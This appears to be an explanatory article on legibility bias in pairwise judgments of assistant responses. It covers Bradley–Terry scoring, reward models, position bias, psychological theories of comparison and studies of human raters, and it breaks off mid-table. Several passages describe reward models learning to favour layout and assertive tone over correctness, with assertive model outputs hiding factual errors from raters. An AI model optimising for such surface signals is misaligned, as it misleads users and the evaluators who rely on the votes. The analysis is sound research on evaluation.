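# Legibility bias in pairwise preference judgments of assistant responses

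## How two responses are compared, and what legibility bias means

In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two assistant responses to the same prompt and says which is better. The judge may be a person or a large language model (LLM), and the verdicts are used both to rank AI models publicly and to train new ones. Legibility bias is the tendency to give too much weight to good qualities that a judge can spot within seconds, such as headings or a cautious phrase, and too little to those that take work to find, such as a correct fact. Researchers more often use the terms "superficial features", "distractors" or "style over substance". They disagree about how strong the effect is, and some recent studies have measured very little of it.

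### Where the comparisons come from

The best-known collection of pairwise judgments belongs to Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and the public ranking excludes votes from people who already knew which models they were judging. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos put the total at more than 82 million votes. Voters choose their own prompts and don't have to check the replies before voting.

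Companies also collect comparisons to train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use a large set of judged pairs to train a reward model, which assigns each response a single number. They then adjust the assistant so that its responses get higher numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the judges are mostly professional workers following detailed written instructions, sometimes users of an app that displays two replies side by side, and increasingly other language models. Labellers may mark how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of five or eight points, but training usually uses only which response they preferred. Lambert also notes that the "chosen" response in such a dataset need not be correct, since it only had to be preferred to the other response, and both may be wrong.

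Automatic evaluation is a third use. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to compare or score responses. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the benchmarking firm uses LLM judges in its test of office work. The judges compare each pair of submissions on the depth and structure of their analysis, and separately on how professional they look. The firm then combines both results with a set of pass-or-fail checks. A professional-looking layout should therefore not affect the comparison of the analysis, but it still counts towards the overall score.

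The alternative to comparing two responses is single scoring, which gives each response a score without showing the other (papers call it pointwise or absolute scoring). One advantage of comparison is that people and models find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one. Strong judges also seem to be more accurate when they see both responses. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested GPT-4o on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs with a known better response. It reached 90.5% accuracy by comparing the responses and 88.0% by scoring each separately. Smaller models were often more accurate with single scoring.

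### From votes to scores

To turn a heap of votes into a ranking, most of these systems use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor a strength *s* and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the stronger side about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every strength changes nothing. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

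The competitors are AI models on a leaderboard and single responses in a reward model, where *s* is the network's output. Training lowers −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected) across all the pairs. This penalty is about 0.31 when the network scores the chosen response one point higher and 1.31 when it scores the rejected one a point higher, so the network changes most where its scores contradict the labeller's choice.

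The formula has no term for why a response won, so if voters reliably favour headings, headings raise *s* just as correct facts do. Analysts can try to separate the two effects by adding a term. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) fit P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + w·x), where *x* describes visible features such as length, headings, bold text and lists, and *w* is the weight that the votes seem to give them. Arena uses a similar extension, which it calls style control.

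### One pair of answers

In an invented example, a user strained their lower back yesterday and has no other symptoms. They ask an assistant for advice in three points, including how much over-the-counter ibuprofen an adult may take in a day.

The formatted answer opens with "As you asked, in three points" and puts each point under a heading. It adds that everyone is different and that a doctor should confirm the advice. It gives the daily limit as 3,200 mg, which is a maximum for patients with a prescription, and suggests an X-ray to be safe.

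The plain answer is three short sentences with no headings. Its advice is to take no more than 1,200 mg a day, keep moving gently, and see a doctor if the pain has not eased in a few weeks. It does not mention an X-ray, because this user does not need one.

| Good quality | Which answer has it | What a judge needs to detect it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | Formatted | A glance | Visible |
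| Statement that it follows the request | Formatted | A glance | Visible |
| A caveat | Formatted | A glance | Visible |
| Brevity | Plain | A glance | Visible |
| Correct daily limit | Plain | A trip to a reliable source | Hidden |
| No needless X-ray | Plain | Medical knowledge, and noticing something absent | Hidden |

A visible virtue is a good quality that a judge can detect by looking at the response for a few seconds. A hidden virtue is one that a judge can detect only by checking facts, applying expertise, noticing an absence or seeing many responses. Calibrated confidence is the clearest example of a virtue that requires seeing many responses, because a judge cannot tell from a single response whether an assistant is right about eight times in ten when it says it is 80% sure.

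Some qualities are only partly legible. Anyone can see that the formatted answer contains a caveat, but it takes medical knowledge to see that the caveat is generic and doesn't address the wrong dose. Both answers make three points, but only one is labeled as doing so. Legibility also depends on the judge, since a pharmacist would probably notice 3,200 mg at once.

### The definition

Legibility bias means giving visible virtues more weight, relative to hidden ones, than the same judge would give after full checking. In the terms of the Bradley–Terry model, suppose a judge's score for a response is

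s = v·V + h·H

where V is the amount of visible virtue in it, H the amount of hidden virtue, and *v* and *h* are the judge's weights. The bias is present when the ratio v/h is higher in the quick judgment than in the fully checked one.

In a made-up example, the formatted answer leads by 2 on visible virtues and trails by 1 on hidden ones. A judge who has looked up the dose and thought about the X-ray gives visible virtues a weight of *v* = 0.5 and hidden ones a weight of *h* = 2. The gap is 0.5 × 2 − 2 × 1 = −1, and the formatted answer wins 27% of the time. In a hurry, the same judge uses *v* = 1 and *h* = 1, so the gap is +1 and the formatted answer wins 73% of the time. The low value of *h* needn't reflect indifference to patients, because a judge who hasn't looked up the dose can't tell whether it is right.

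The careful judge still gives headings some credit. A preference for clear writing is legitimate, and it becomes legibility bias only when clarity gets too much weight. Lambert argues that style is a real source of value to readers. A list can make a dose easier to find, and a hedge is honest when the evidence is thin. A recent judging prompt, printed in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), makes a similar distinction. It puts correctness first and tells the judge not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone "by themselves", so the judge can still reward formatting that helps.

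The excess is harder to measure than to define, as a large medical dataset shows. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 pairwise votes by more than 700 clinicians on answers from 13 language models. For 5,168 of these comparisons, the voter had also rated both answers. Clinicians seldom voted against their own ratings, choosing the answer they had rated less accurate in 2.1% of cases and the one they had rated more harmful in 4.0%. But in 39% of votes they had rated the winner no more accurate than the loser, and in 46% no less harmful. A statistical model using only the answers' length and their ratings for clarity and completeness predicted the votes slightly better than one using only the ratings for accuracy and harmlessness (0.588 against 0.551 on a scale of fit where 1 is perfect).

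The evidence is weaker than it appears for Elhassan and colleagues' interpretation, which is that surface plausibility won these votes, much as a formatted answer beats a plain one. Completeness makes a medical answer better, and it is often hard to see. The two sets of ratings also overlap a great deal, since a model with all the features reaches only 0.731. And the votes in which the winner is "no more accurate" include every pair of equally accurate answers, where picking the clearer one is about the best a clinician could do. The votes show that visible qualities affect clinicians' choices, but they cannot show that these qualities count for more than the same clinicians would want after checking the answers.

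### Position bias and noise

Position bias, a preference for whichever response comes first or second, can also affect a verdict, regardless of headings or hedges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured it in 21 LLM judges by presenting each pair in both orders and recording how far the first slot's share of wins differed from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B, for which one slot won about 69% of the time. Even capable judges can be inconsistent on harder material. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked the same slot in both orders, and so chose a different response each time, on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

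The standard way to balance out position bias is to have the judge compare the two responses twice, with the order reversed the second time, and average the results. This does not reduce legibility bias, because each response has the same headings in either order.

Noise is variation in a judge's verdicts that favours no particular feature. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a lot of noise when two responses are close in quality, because the outcome is then close to a coin flip. Brocai and Becker (2026) show in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that this noise does little harm to a ranking because it averages out over many comparisons. They also found position bias mostly in close pairs. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini judged which of two school texts was easier to read, it kept its verdict after the order was changed for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter.

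Legibility bias pushes in one direction, so collecting more votes doesn't remove it. Suppose formatted answers get an undeserved bonus of 0.4 in strength. A formatted answer then beats an equally good unformatted one about 60% of the time, and more votes only estimate that 60% more precisely. A judge can also be consistent and still be biased. Norman and colleagues found two judges that almost always repeated their own verdicts on a second run but had a severe position bias.

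### Three predictions

If legibility bias is real, it should leave traces that taste, position and chance would not jointly produce.

The first prediction is that when two responses are equally good, the one with more visible virtues wins. Testing this requires pairs that differ in nothing else. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, built such pairs by adding a distractor feature, one irrelevant to the criterion the judge was told to apply. Four open models from the Llama and Qwen families judged which response better followed a set of formatting rules. Both responses followed every rule, but one was also more assertive, wordier or more flattering, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges called a tie in fewer than 8% of cases and tended to favour the altered version.

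Other results suggest that style matters less. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges (correlations of about 0.01 or less), though length is only one visible feature and their pairs were not equal in quality. Remeli and Hardt had LLM judges compare answers to benchmark questions with known solutions. In almost 60% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so style could have decided many of the verdicts. Yet the resulting ranking of models closely matched their ranking by accuracy, with a rank correlation above 0.9, and correcting for style barely changed it. On those evenly matched pairs, however, repeating material after the final answer did win votes. Style can therefore sway a judge on single pairs without distorting the ranking built from its votes, for instance if all the models repeat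 material about equally often. This makes the bias less worrying for leaderboards than for reward models trained on the pairs themselves.

The second prediction is that the effect is stronger in pairwise comparison than in single scoring. The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs whose verdict changes when only a distractor feature is added. When Tripathi and colleagues added a distractor to the response that a judge had first rejected, about 35% of pairwise verdicts flipped, compared with 9% under single scoring. However, a low flip rate may only mean that the scale is too coarse to register the preference. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge recorded speech, whole-number scores hid one judge's dislike of added silence. The judge gave identical single scores to about 85% of recordings with and without the silence, but picked the padded version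 only 7% of the time in direct comparison.

The third prediction is that the effect shrinks when judges have time, expertise or tools to check the answers. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a preference for headings that survives full checking is a taste, which extra time should not remove. Lambert suggests that longer answers can feel more trustworthy to users who evaluate them quickly, and checking should correct that impression. The clinicians' votes are relevant to expertise, but they can't show whether it reduces the effect, because no lay group judged the same answers. A proper test would have the same judges compare the same pair twice, once quickly and once with the dose tables open, and measure whether they choose the formatted answer less often when they can check.

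## Why a quick comparison can overweight what is easy to see

The back-pain example assumed that a judge in a hurry gives headings more weight than a careful judge would. Research on how people simplify choices makes this plausible. But in some well-known experiments, people who saw two options side by side often used information that they ignored when they saw only one, which is evidence against the assumption. There is also a statistical argument that even a judge who takes no shortcuts should lean towards what is easy to see.

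### Saving effort

To compare the two back-pain answers properly, a judge would have to assess the dose, the X-ray, the caveat and the layout, decide how much each matters, and add up the results. Psychologists call this a compensatory strategy, because a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another. People using a noncompensatory strategy don't add up the results. *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior*, a study of bank loan officers, describes a common version. As the number of options or features grows, people tend to discard any option that falls short on a single feature, whatever its other merits.

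Payne (1982), in *Contingent Decision Behavior*, reviewed explanations of when people simplify their decisions. One is that they weigh the effort a strategy takes against the risk of a mistake. Payne reports Russo and Dosher's suggestion that this trade-off is why people choosing between two options often compare them one feature at a time, and that avoiding effort may matter more to them than avoiding error. This would favour the formatted back-pain answer, because a judge can compare headings in a second but needs a reliable source to compare the doses. If the judge starts with the easiest feature and stops at the first clear difference, they never compare the doses.

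The evidence for this is less direct than it looks. Payne's experiments, published in 1976, found that people simplify more as the number of options grows. A pair is the smallest possible choice, so any pressure to simplify would have to come from the length and difficulty of the answers. Simplifying also doesn't always favour the answer that looks better. In 1974 Peter Wright found that people under time pressure concentrated on negative information, and a judge who did that would look for faults in the formatted answer.

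Payne also discusses a rival explanation from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who compared such effects to optical illusions. On this view, people are usually unaware of the effects, and incentives should do little to remove them. Paying raters for accuracy should help if they are saving effort, but much less if the effect is closer to an illusion.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) extends the effort-saving idea to LLM judges. It gives the hypothetical example of an interviewer who has to choose between two engineers and picks the more fluent speaker over the one with stronger technical skills. The LLM judges in the study did worse comparing pairs than scoring responses one at a time when the responses were designed to mislead, though they did better comparing pairs when the responses were ordinary. The study did not measure anything in the models that corresponds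 to mental effort, so the effort-saving explanation is still an analogy for LLM judges.

Some raters may not even have a settled preference to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people who label training data often construct a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. They analysed two datasets of human ratings and removed the least consistent annotators. This reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators had only been adding random noise, the averages should have moved much less. However, the verdicts were about harm, on which people's values differ, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The results show that inconsistent ratings can be skewed in one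 direction, but they don't show that these ratings favour responses with headings.

### Differences that line up

Comparing two things involves matching up their parts. Both back-pain answers give a daily limit, so the gap between 3,200 mg and 1,200 mg is what psychologists call an alignable difference. The X-ray in one answer is a nonalignable difference because nothing in the other answer corresponds to it.

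Arthur Markman and Douglas Medin reported in 1995 that people rely more on alignable differences when they choose. This fits a broader argument in *Comparison and choice* (Medin, Goldstone and Markman, 1995) that choosing between things and judging their similarity share several processes, including dynamic weighting, in which the importance of a feature can shift with the comparison. But in 2004 Zachary Estes and Uri Hasson disputed the claim that alignable differences are more salient.

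Even if Markman and Medin are right, alignment doesn't consistently favour strengths that are easy to see. It should draw attention to the dose, the most important hidden difference between the two answers, and away from the X-ray, so the plain answer would get little credit for leaving the X-ray out. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect judges to neglect sound omissions, but no general reason to expect them to neglect correct facts.

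### How comparison can help

The strongest evidence in favour of comparison comes from research on shopping. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine buying a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw and priced both dictionaries, and others only one.

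Students who saw both dictionaries offered an average of about $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller. Those who saw only one offered an average of about $20 for the larger or $24 for the smaller. The change between the two conditions was highly significant (t = 4.56, p < 0.001), but the preference for the smaller dictionary among students who saw only one was much less certain (t = 1.69, p = 0.1). The experiment is therefore better evidence that comparison changes how people weigh a dictionary's features than that people who see only one prefer the smaller.

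Hsee argued that most students didn't know whether 10,000 entries was a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone could tell that a torn cover was bad. Students who saw only one dictionary therefore had to rely mostly on the cover, while those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries as the other. Hsee called a quality hard to evaluate if people cannot tell how good a given value is without a comparison, and predicted that such qualities would count for more when people see the options together.

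A second experiment tested this explanation by changing what people knew. It asked 202 students to price two CD players, one with better sound and room for 5 discs, the other with worse sound and room for 20. The descriptions gave sound quality as a distortion figure, 0.003% or 0.01%, and explained that lower was better. Half of the students also learned that most players fell between 0.002% and 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

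| What students saw | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | $228 | $204 |
| One player | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, plus the usual range | $222 | $186 |
| One player, plus the usual range | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, the preference reversed as it had with the dictionaries. With it, the better-sounding player won either way, which suggests that the students had lacked a scale. Hsee and colleagues found the same thing without any comparison, in a study where 294 students rated a university applicant from one unfamiliar test score. When they knew nothing about the test, their average ratings on a 10-point scale rose only from 5.1 for a score of 1,100 to 5.8 for a score of 1,400. When they knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the ratings ran from 3.0 to 8.3. A rating made without a comparison can thus reflect differences in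 a quality if the judge has reference points for it.

This is close to the opposite of the effort-saving prediction. If people judge assistants' answers this way, single scoring should favour qualities that are easy to assess in isolation, and comparison should give substance more weight. The "Dr. Fox" studies support this. In them, students rated slick lecturers who covered little above duller ones who covered the material in depth. The educational psychologist Herbert Marsh suggested in 1984 that students could judge expressiveness on its own but had no standard for how much a lecture should cover. He predicted that comparing a full lecture with a thin one would make their ratings more accurate.

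### Hard to scale and hard to detect

One way to reconcile these findings is to distinguish two reasons a quality can be hard to judge. A quality is hard to scale if the judge can see its level in a response but doesn't know how good that level is. It is hard to detect if the judge can't see its level in the response. Comparison may help much more with qualities that are hard to scale than with those that are hard to detect.

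Hsee's experiments concerned only qualities that were hard to scale. The descriptions stated the number of entries and the distortion figure, so nobody had to count entries or test the sound. If a bookseller had exaggerated the number of entries, putting the dictionaries side by side would not have exposed the lie and might have made it more effective. Hsee and colleagues also explicitly assume that people know whether a higher or lower value is better. More entries are better than fewer, but the better daily limit for ibuprofen is the correct one, whether it is higher or lower.

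The running example shows where the distinction works and where it needs refining:

| Quality | Can a lay judge see it? | What comparison adds |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Yes | A sense of how long an answer needs to be |
| Headings | Yes | Little, since they are easy to judge alone |
| Correct daily limit | Only the number, not whether it is right | A sign that at least one answer is wrong |
| No needless X-ray | Only by noticing an absence | The absence becomes obvious, but its value does not |

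Brevity, like the number of entries in a dictionary, is easier to judge by comparison. Someone who reads only the formatted answer may not realise how much shorter it could be until they see the plain one.

A user who sees only the formatted answer has no particular reason to doubt its dose of 3,200 mg, whereas a judge who sees both answers can tell that they disagree. Noticing this helps if the judge then looks up the limit. Otherwise the judge can only guess which number is right, and the formatted answer still has an obvious advantage in layout.

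Comparison could make the verdict worse in the X-ray case. A lay judge would see that only one answer suggests a scan, but may mistake the scan for thoroughness. Seeing a difference helps little if the judge doesn't know which answer it favors. A pharmacist comparing the doses does know, so if the proposal is right, comparison should help experts more than lay judges on hidden virtues. An experiment could test this by having both groups judge the same answers singly and in pairs.

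Comparison can also exaggerate differences that hardly matter in use. Hsee and colleagues describe a shopper who picks an ugly pair of loudspeakers because they sound slightly better in the shop. At home, with nothing to compare them to, the shopper no longer hears the difference but still notices that they are ugly. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether evaluating options either together or separately is reliable. Users of assistants normally see one answer at a time, so a small difference in tone may decide a comparison without affecting anyone's experience. A difference in the ibuprofen dose still matters, because too much can harm a user who never sees the other answer.

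### A rational judge with an unreliable impression

Even a judge who makes the best possible use of the available information can give too little weight to good qualities that are hard to see. The argument for this uses a standard statistical result about signal extraction, the estimation of a quantity from a noisy measurement of it.

Let H be the plain answer's lead in hidden quality and V its lead in visible quality, in units that make the two equally valuable. The plain answer is better overall if H + V is above zero. The judge sees V exactly but gets only a rough impression of H:

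impression = H + error

Suppose that across many pairs H follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the error has mean 0 and variance 3. The impressions then have a total variance of 4, of which only 1 comes from real differences between answers. The judge's best estimate of H is therefore

estimate of H = 1 / (1 + 3) × impression = 1/4 × impression

Because most of the variation in the impression is error, the judge gives it less weight but does not ignore it completely.

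If the plain answer is better by 1.0 on hidden quality and worse by 0.3 on visible quality, it is better overall by 0.7, and a judge who had checked everything would always choose it. The quick judge chooses it only if a quarter of the impression exceeds 0.3, so the impression must be above 1.2. Impressions of this pair centre on the true value of 1.0, with a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73. The threshold is 0.12 standard deviations above the centre, and about 45% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the better answer loses more often than it wins.

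The right-hand column of the table repeats the calculation for a judge who has had time to check some facts, which cuts the error variance to 1/3:

| Step | Error variance 3 | Error variance 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the impression | 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25 | 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75 |
| Impression needed to outweigh 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2 | 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4 |
| Standard deviation of impressions | 1.73 | 0.58 |
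| Threshold's distance from 1.0, in standard deviations | 0.12 above | 1.04 below |
| Plain answer wins | 45% | 85% |

The quick judge meets the definition of legibility bias, because visible quality counts for four times as much as hidden quality in the quick judgment, while the two count equally after full checking. Yet this weighting is not a mistake. Suppose that V also varies from pair to pair with variance 1, independently of H. A judge who gives the impression of hidden quality a weight of 1/4 picks the better answer 79% of the time. A judge who takes every impression at face value does so 72% of the time, which is worse than the 75% for a judge who ignores hidden quality altogether.

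Some evidence suggests that people do discount uncertain information in this way. Hsee cites a 1992 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which adjectives influenced people's impressions less when the adjectives' value was uncertain, and suggests that the same may be true of qualities that are hard to evaluate. If so, comparison would work by making the judge less uncertain about these qualities, as it does for dictionary entries.

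The calculation assumes that visible and hidden quality are unrelated. If tidy answers also tend to be correct, a rational judge should treat tidiness as evidence of correctness and give it even more weight. That is reasonable as long as tidiness and correctness stay correlated, but training an assistant on such votes could weaken the correlation, because headings are much easier to add than correct doses.

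Signal extraction alone does not explain why the bias would be stronger in pairs than in single scores, because the judge's impression could be just as noisy in both. If experiments find a difference, something else must be contributing, such as judges saving effort or having less time for each answer. Signal extraction also does not explain why a judge would reward an irrelevant feature, unless the judge takes it as a sign of quality. The judges who favoured wordier or more assertive answers when both answers followed every formatting rule may have taken those features as signs of quality, or they may have ignored the criterion.

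### When sensible verdicts make a bad training signal

A judge's job is to choose between two finished answers, but a reward model trained on the votes affects which answers an assistant will write. The quick judge chooses the plain answer when (H + error)/4 + V is above zero. Multiplying by four turns this into

H + 4V + error > 0

so the chance of winning depends on H + 4V. A reward model that fits these votes well will therefore treat one unit of visible quality as worth four units of hidden quality. Suppose that a change to the assistant's answers adds one unit of visible quality and removes three units of hidden quality. The reward rises by one (4 − 3), although the answers have become worse by two (1 − 3).

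Collecting more votes cannot remove a bias, and it can make the verdict on a pair worse. Suppose that 101 quick judges, whose errors are independent, vote on the pair from the table. Each judge chooses the better answer 45% of the time, so the better answer wins a majority only about 18% of the time. If the judges had averaged their impressions before deciding, the error variance would have fallen to 3/101, and they would have chosen the better answer almost every time. Each judge is right to discount a single unreliable impression, but a vote records only the choice made after discounting. In practice, averaging would help less, because judges who haven't looked up the dose are likely to make the same mistake.

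Economists have studied a similar problem in the design of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills well but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for scores may lead teachers to neglect these qualities. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students test answers to improve a performance rating.

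The model has a formula for the best bonus. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, it simplifies to

best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on creative thinking, and *d* is how much effort on creative thinking each extra unit on basic skills displaces. In an invented case where both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and *d* is a half, the best bonus is 0.5, half of what basic skills are worth. If every extra hour on basic skills takes an hour from creative thinking, the best bonus is zero. And if creative thinking is worth 3 and *d* is a half, the answer is −0.5, so the school should pay less as scores rise. The formula assumes that teachers put some effort into creative thinking even without a bonus for it.

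Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result. In their model, a builder chooses how much attention to give a job and how to divide it between finishing on time, which the customer can measure, and working carefully, which the customer can't. They assume the builder will put in some work even for a flat fee. If the job is worthless without careful work, the best contract pays a flat fee, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all of the builder's attention to the deadline.

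The parallel with assistants is loose, because a model in training earns no wage and doesn't get tired. But response length and the amount of training are still limited, and improvements in layout can use them up, leaving less for accuracy. Hidden quality is also partly measured, since quick judges give it a quarter of the weight it deserves. The problem would be closer to the builder's if a developer replaced the votes with a rubric of only easy-to-check criteria. The nearest equivalent of a flat fee would be to train only lightly on the reward, or not at all.

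Rewarding a visible virtue is not always harmful in this model. If work on one task makes the other easier, *d* is negative and the best bonus is higher than it would be for the measured task alone. Setting out a dose calculation in steps, for instance, makes an answer easier to follow and may also prevent errors. The harm comes from rewarding visible virtues that compete with hidden ones, as when a generic caveat replaces a specific warning.

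When two tasks compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage the neglected one either by rewarding it directly or by reducing the reward for the other. For preference data, a developer could do the first by giving judges the time and tools to check facts. In the worked example, cutting the error variance from 3 to 1/3 reduces the relative weight of visible quality from 4 to about 1.3. The developer could do the second by subtracting some of the credit for layout from the reward, but doing this well would require knowing how much of that credit was undeserved.

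## What human raters notice and what they miss

In the signal-extraction example, the quick judge gave hidden quality a quarter of the weight it deserved, but the numbers were invented. Measuring the weight real raters give it requires knowing which faults each answer has and how much each fault lowers the raters' opinion of it. Studies of human raters suggest that obvious faults, such as a refusal to answer, lower their opinion more than factual errors do. It is less clear how much the same raters would change their minds if they checked the answers.

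### Which errors lower a score

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 responses to requests to summarise a news article, describe a product or explain how to do something. Four language models wrote most of the responses, and the rest were reference answers from existing datasets. One group of online workers marked each response for ten kinds of error. A separate group, who never saw the list of errors, gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

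The ten errors take very different amounts of work to detect:

| What a rater has to do | Errors |
|---|---|
| Glance at the text | Refusing a reasonable request, bad grammar or spelling |
| Read the text and the request | Wrong format or length, irrelevance, repetition, offensive or harmful content, posing as a person |
| Compare details closely | Misrepresenting the request, self-contradiction |
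| Look things up | Factual errors |

Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each error lowered the overall score, using the formula

score ≈ b − w₁E₁ − w₂E₂ − … − w₁₀E₁₀

where *b* is the score of a text with no errors, each *E* is 1 if the markers found that error and 0 if they didn't, and each *w* is the number of points the error costs. They fitted the weights by Lasso regression, which looks for the most accurate predictions but charges a small penalty for every weight above or below zero. An error that barely helps to predict the score therefore gets a weight of exactly zero.

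Refusal had the largest weight. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request also lowered the score, but by much less. Four of the ten errors had no weight at all, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so the result is weak evidence about whether raters mind offensive language, for example. The markers also agreed more on refusals than on factual errors, reaching 0.94 and 0.64 respectively on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

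Legibility bias predicts this pattern, but there are two other explanations for it. One is that refusals really are worse. A refusal leaves the user with nothing, while a wrong detail may spoil one sentence of a useful summary, so a rater who had checked everything might also penalise refusals more.

The other is that the regression relied on the markers' judgments, and unreliable marks make an error look less important to scorers than it is. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 texts contain a factual error, that the scorers deduct a full point from each of those texts, and that the markers flag 40 texts, half of them wrongly. The flagged texts lose 0.5 points on average. The other 960 texts, 180 of which contain errors, lose an average of 0.19. The regression would estimate the penalty for a factual error at about 0.31 points instead of the full point the scorers deducted. Real scorers probably missed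 some errors, since nobody had asked them to check facts, but we can't tell how much they missed from the low weight alone.

The experiment also did not quite test pairwise choice, because raters did not have to choose between two texts. They saw them side by side but scored each one separately, so they could give both the same score.

Asking raters about one quality at a time did not stop other qualities from affecting their answers. To check attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a text with another that the same model had written for a different request. Raters gave the misplaced text the lower score more than 97% of the time, so most were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced texts. Putting a text under the wrong request doesn't make it less true, and raters had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the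 request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick impression of the whole text, which then affects their judgment of each part.

### Errors in an assertive tone

A second experiment tested whether tone affects how many errors people find. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. They also marked a sample of the texts themselves, more carefully, to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, the shares of texts marked as containing a factual error were:

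| Tone | Online workers | Hosking and colleagues | Workers' rate as a share of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The researchers found factual errors in the assertive texts about twice as often as in the cautious ones, but the workers marked errors in the assertive texts less than a third as often as in the cautious ones. A developer who relied on the workers' marks would therefore have picked the less accurate style. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

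Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased. Assertive text is also easy to recognise, so they could not have been entirely blind to tone. This seems unlikely to have produced a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%, but it could have widened it.

The workers found factual errors about equally often in complex texts (4.4%) and simple ones (5.1%), while the researchers found fewer in the complex texts (18.6% versus 25.0%). The workers trusted the assertive texts, even though accuracy in this experiment was associated with complex language and not with an assertive tone. Trusting an assertive tone may work better elsewhere, since people who sound confident may often know more than people who don't.

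Repetition is easy to notice for anyone who reads a text through, yet the workers often missed it, which does not fit a simple division between visible and hidden faults. They found repetition in 1.2% of the assertive texts and 3.2% of the complex texts, while the researchers found it in 10.5% and 15.2%. Careless reading or a good overall impression could explain the misses, but difficulty of checking could not.

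Overall scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but the correlation doesn't show which caused which, because a good answer may also sound more assertive. Even among equally well-rated texts, those from Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than those from Meta's Llama 2. Hosking and colleagues tentatively link the difference to Llama 2's more extensive training on human feedback, but the models differed in other ways too.

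### What predicts votes in seven datasets

Hosking and colleagues decided in advance which errors to look for, so they could not discover an influence they hadn't thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead extracted the features from the data. They studied seven preference datasets, including Arena votes, Reddit upvotes, and HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons for training helpful and harmless assistants.

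The method has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. Subtracting one list from the other gives a numerical description of how the two responses differ.
2. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder compresses this difference into 32 features and then tries to rebuild the original numbers from them. On average only about four features may be active for any pair, which pushes each feature towards one recurring difference, such as the use of headings. The votes play no part in this step.
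3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the two match well enough.
4. A regression estimates how the feature relates to the votes:

P(A beats B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here *z* is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The model resembles Bradley–Terry with an added term for style, but it has no strength parameter for each competitor. Movva and colleagues convert β into the change in win rate between responses with and without the feature, holding the difference in length fixed.

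Some of the largest effects, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset | Whose preferences | Higher win rate | Lower win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
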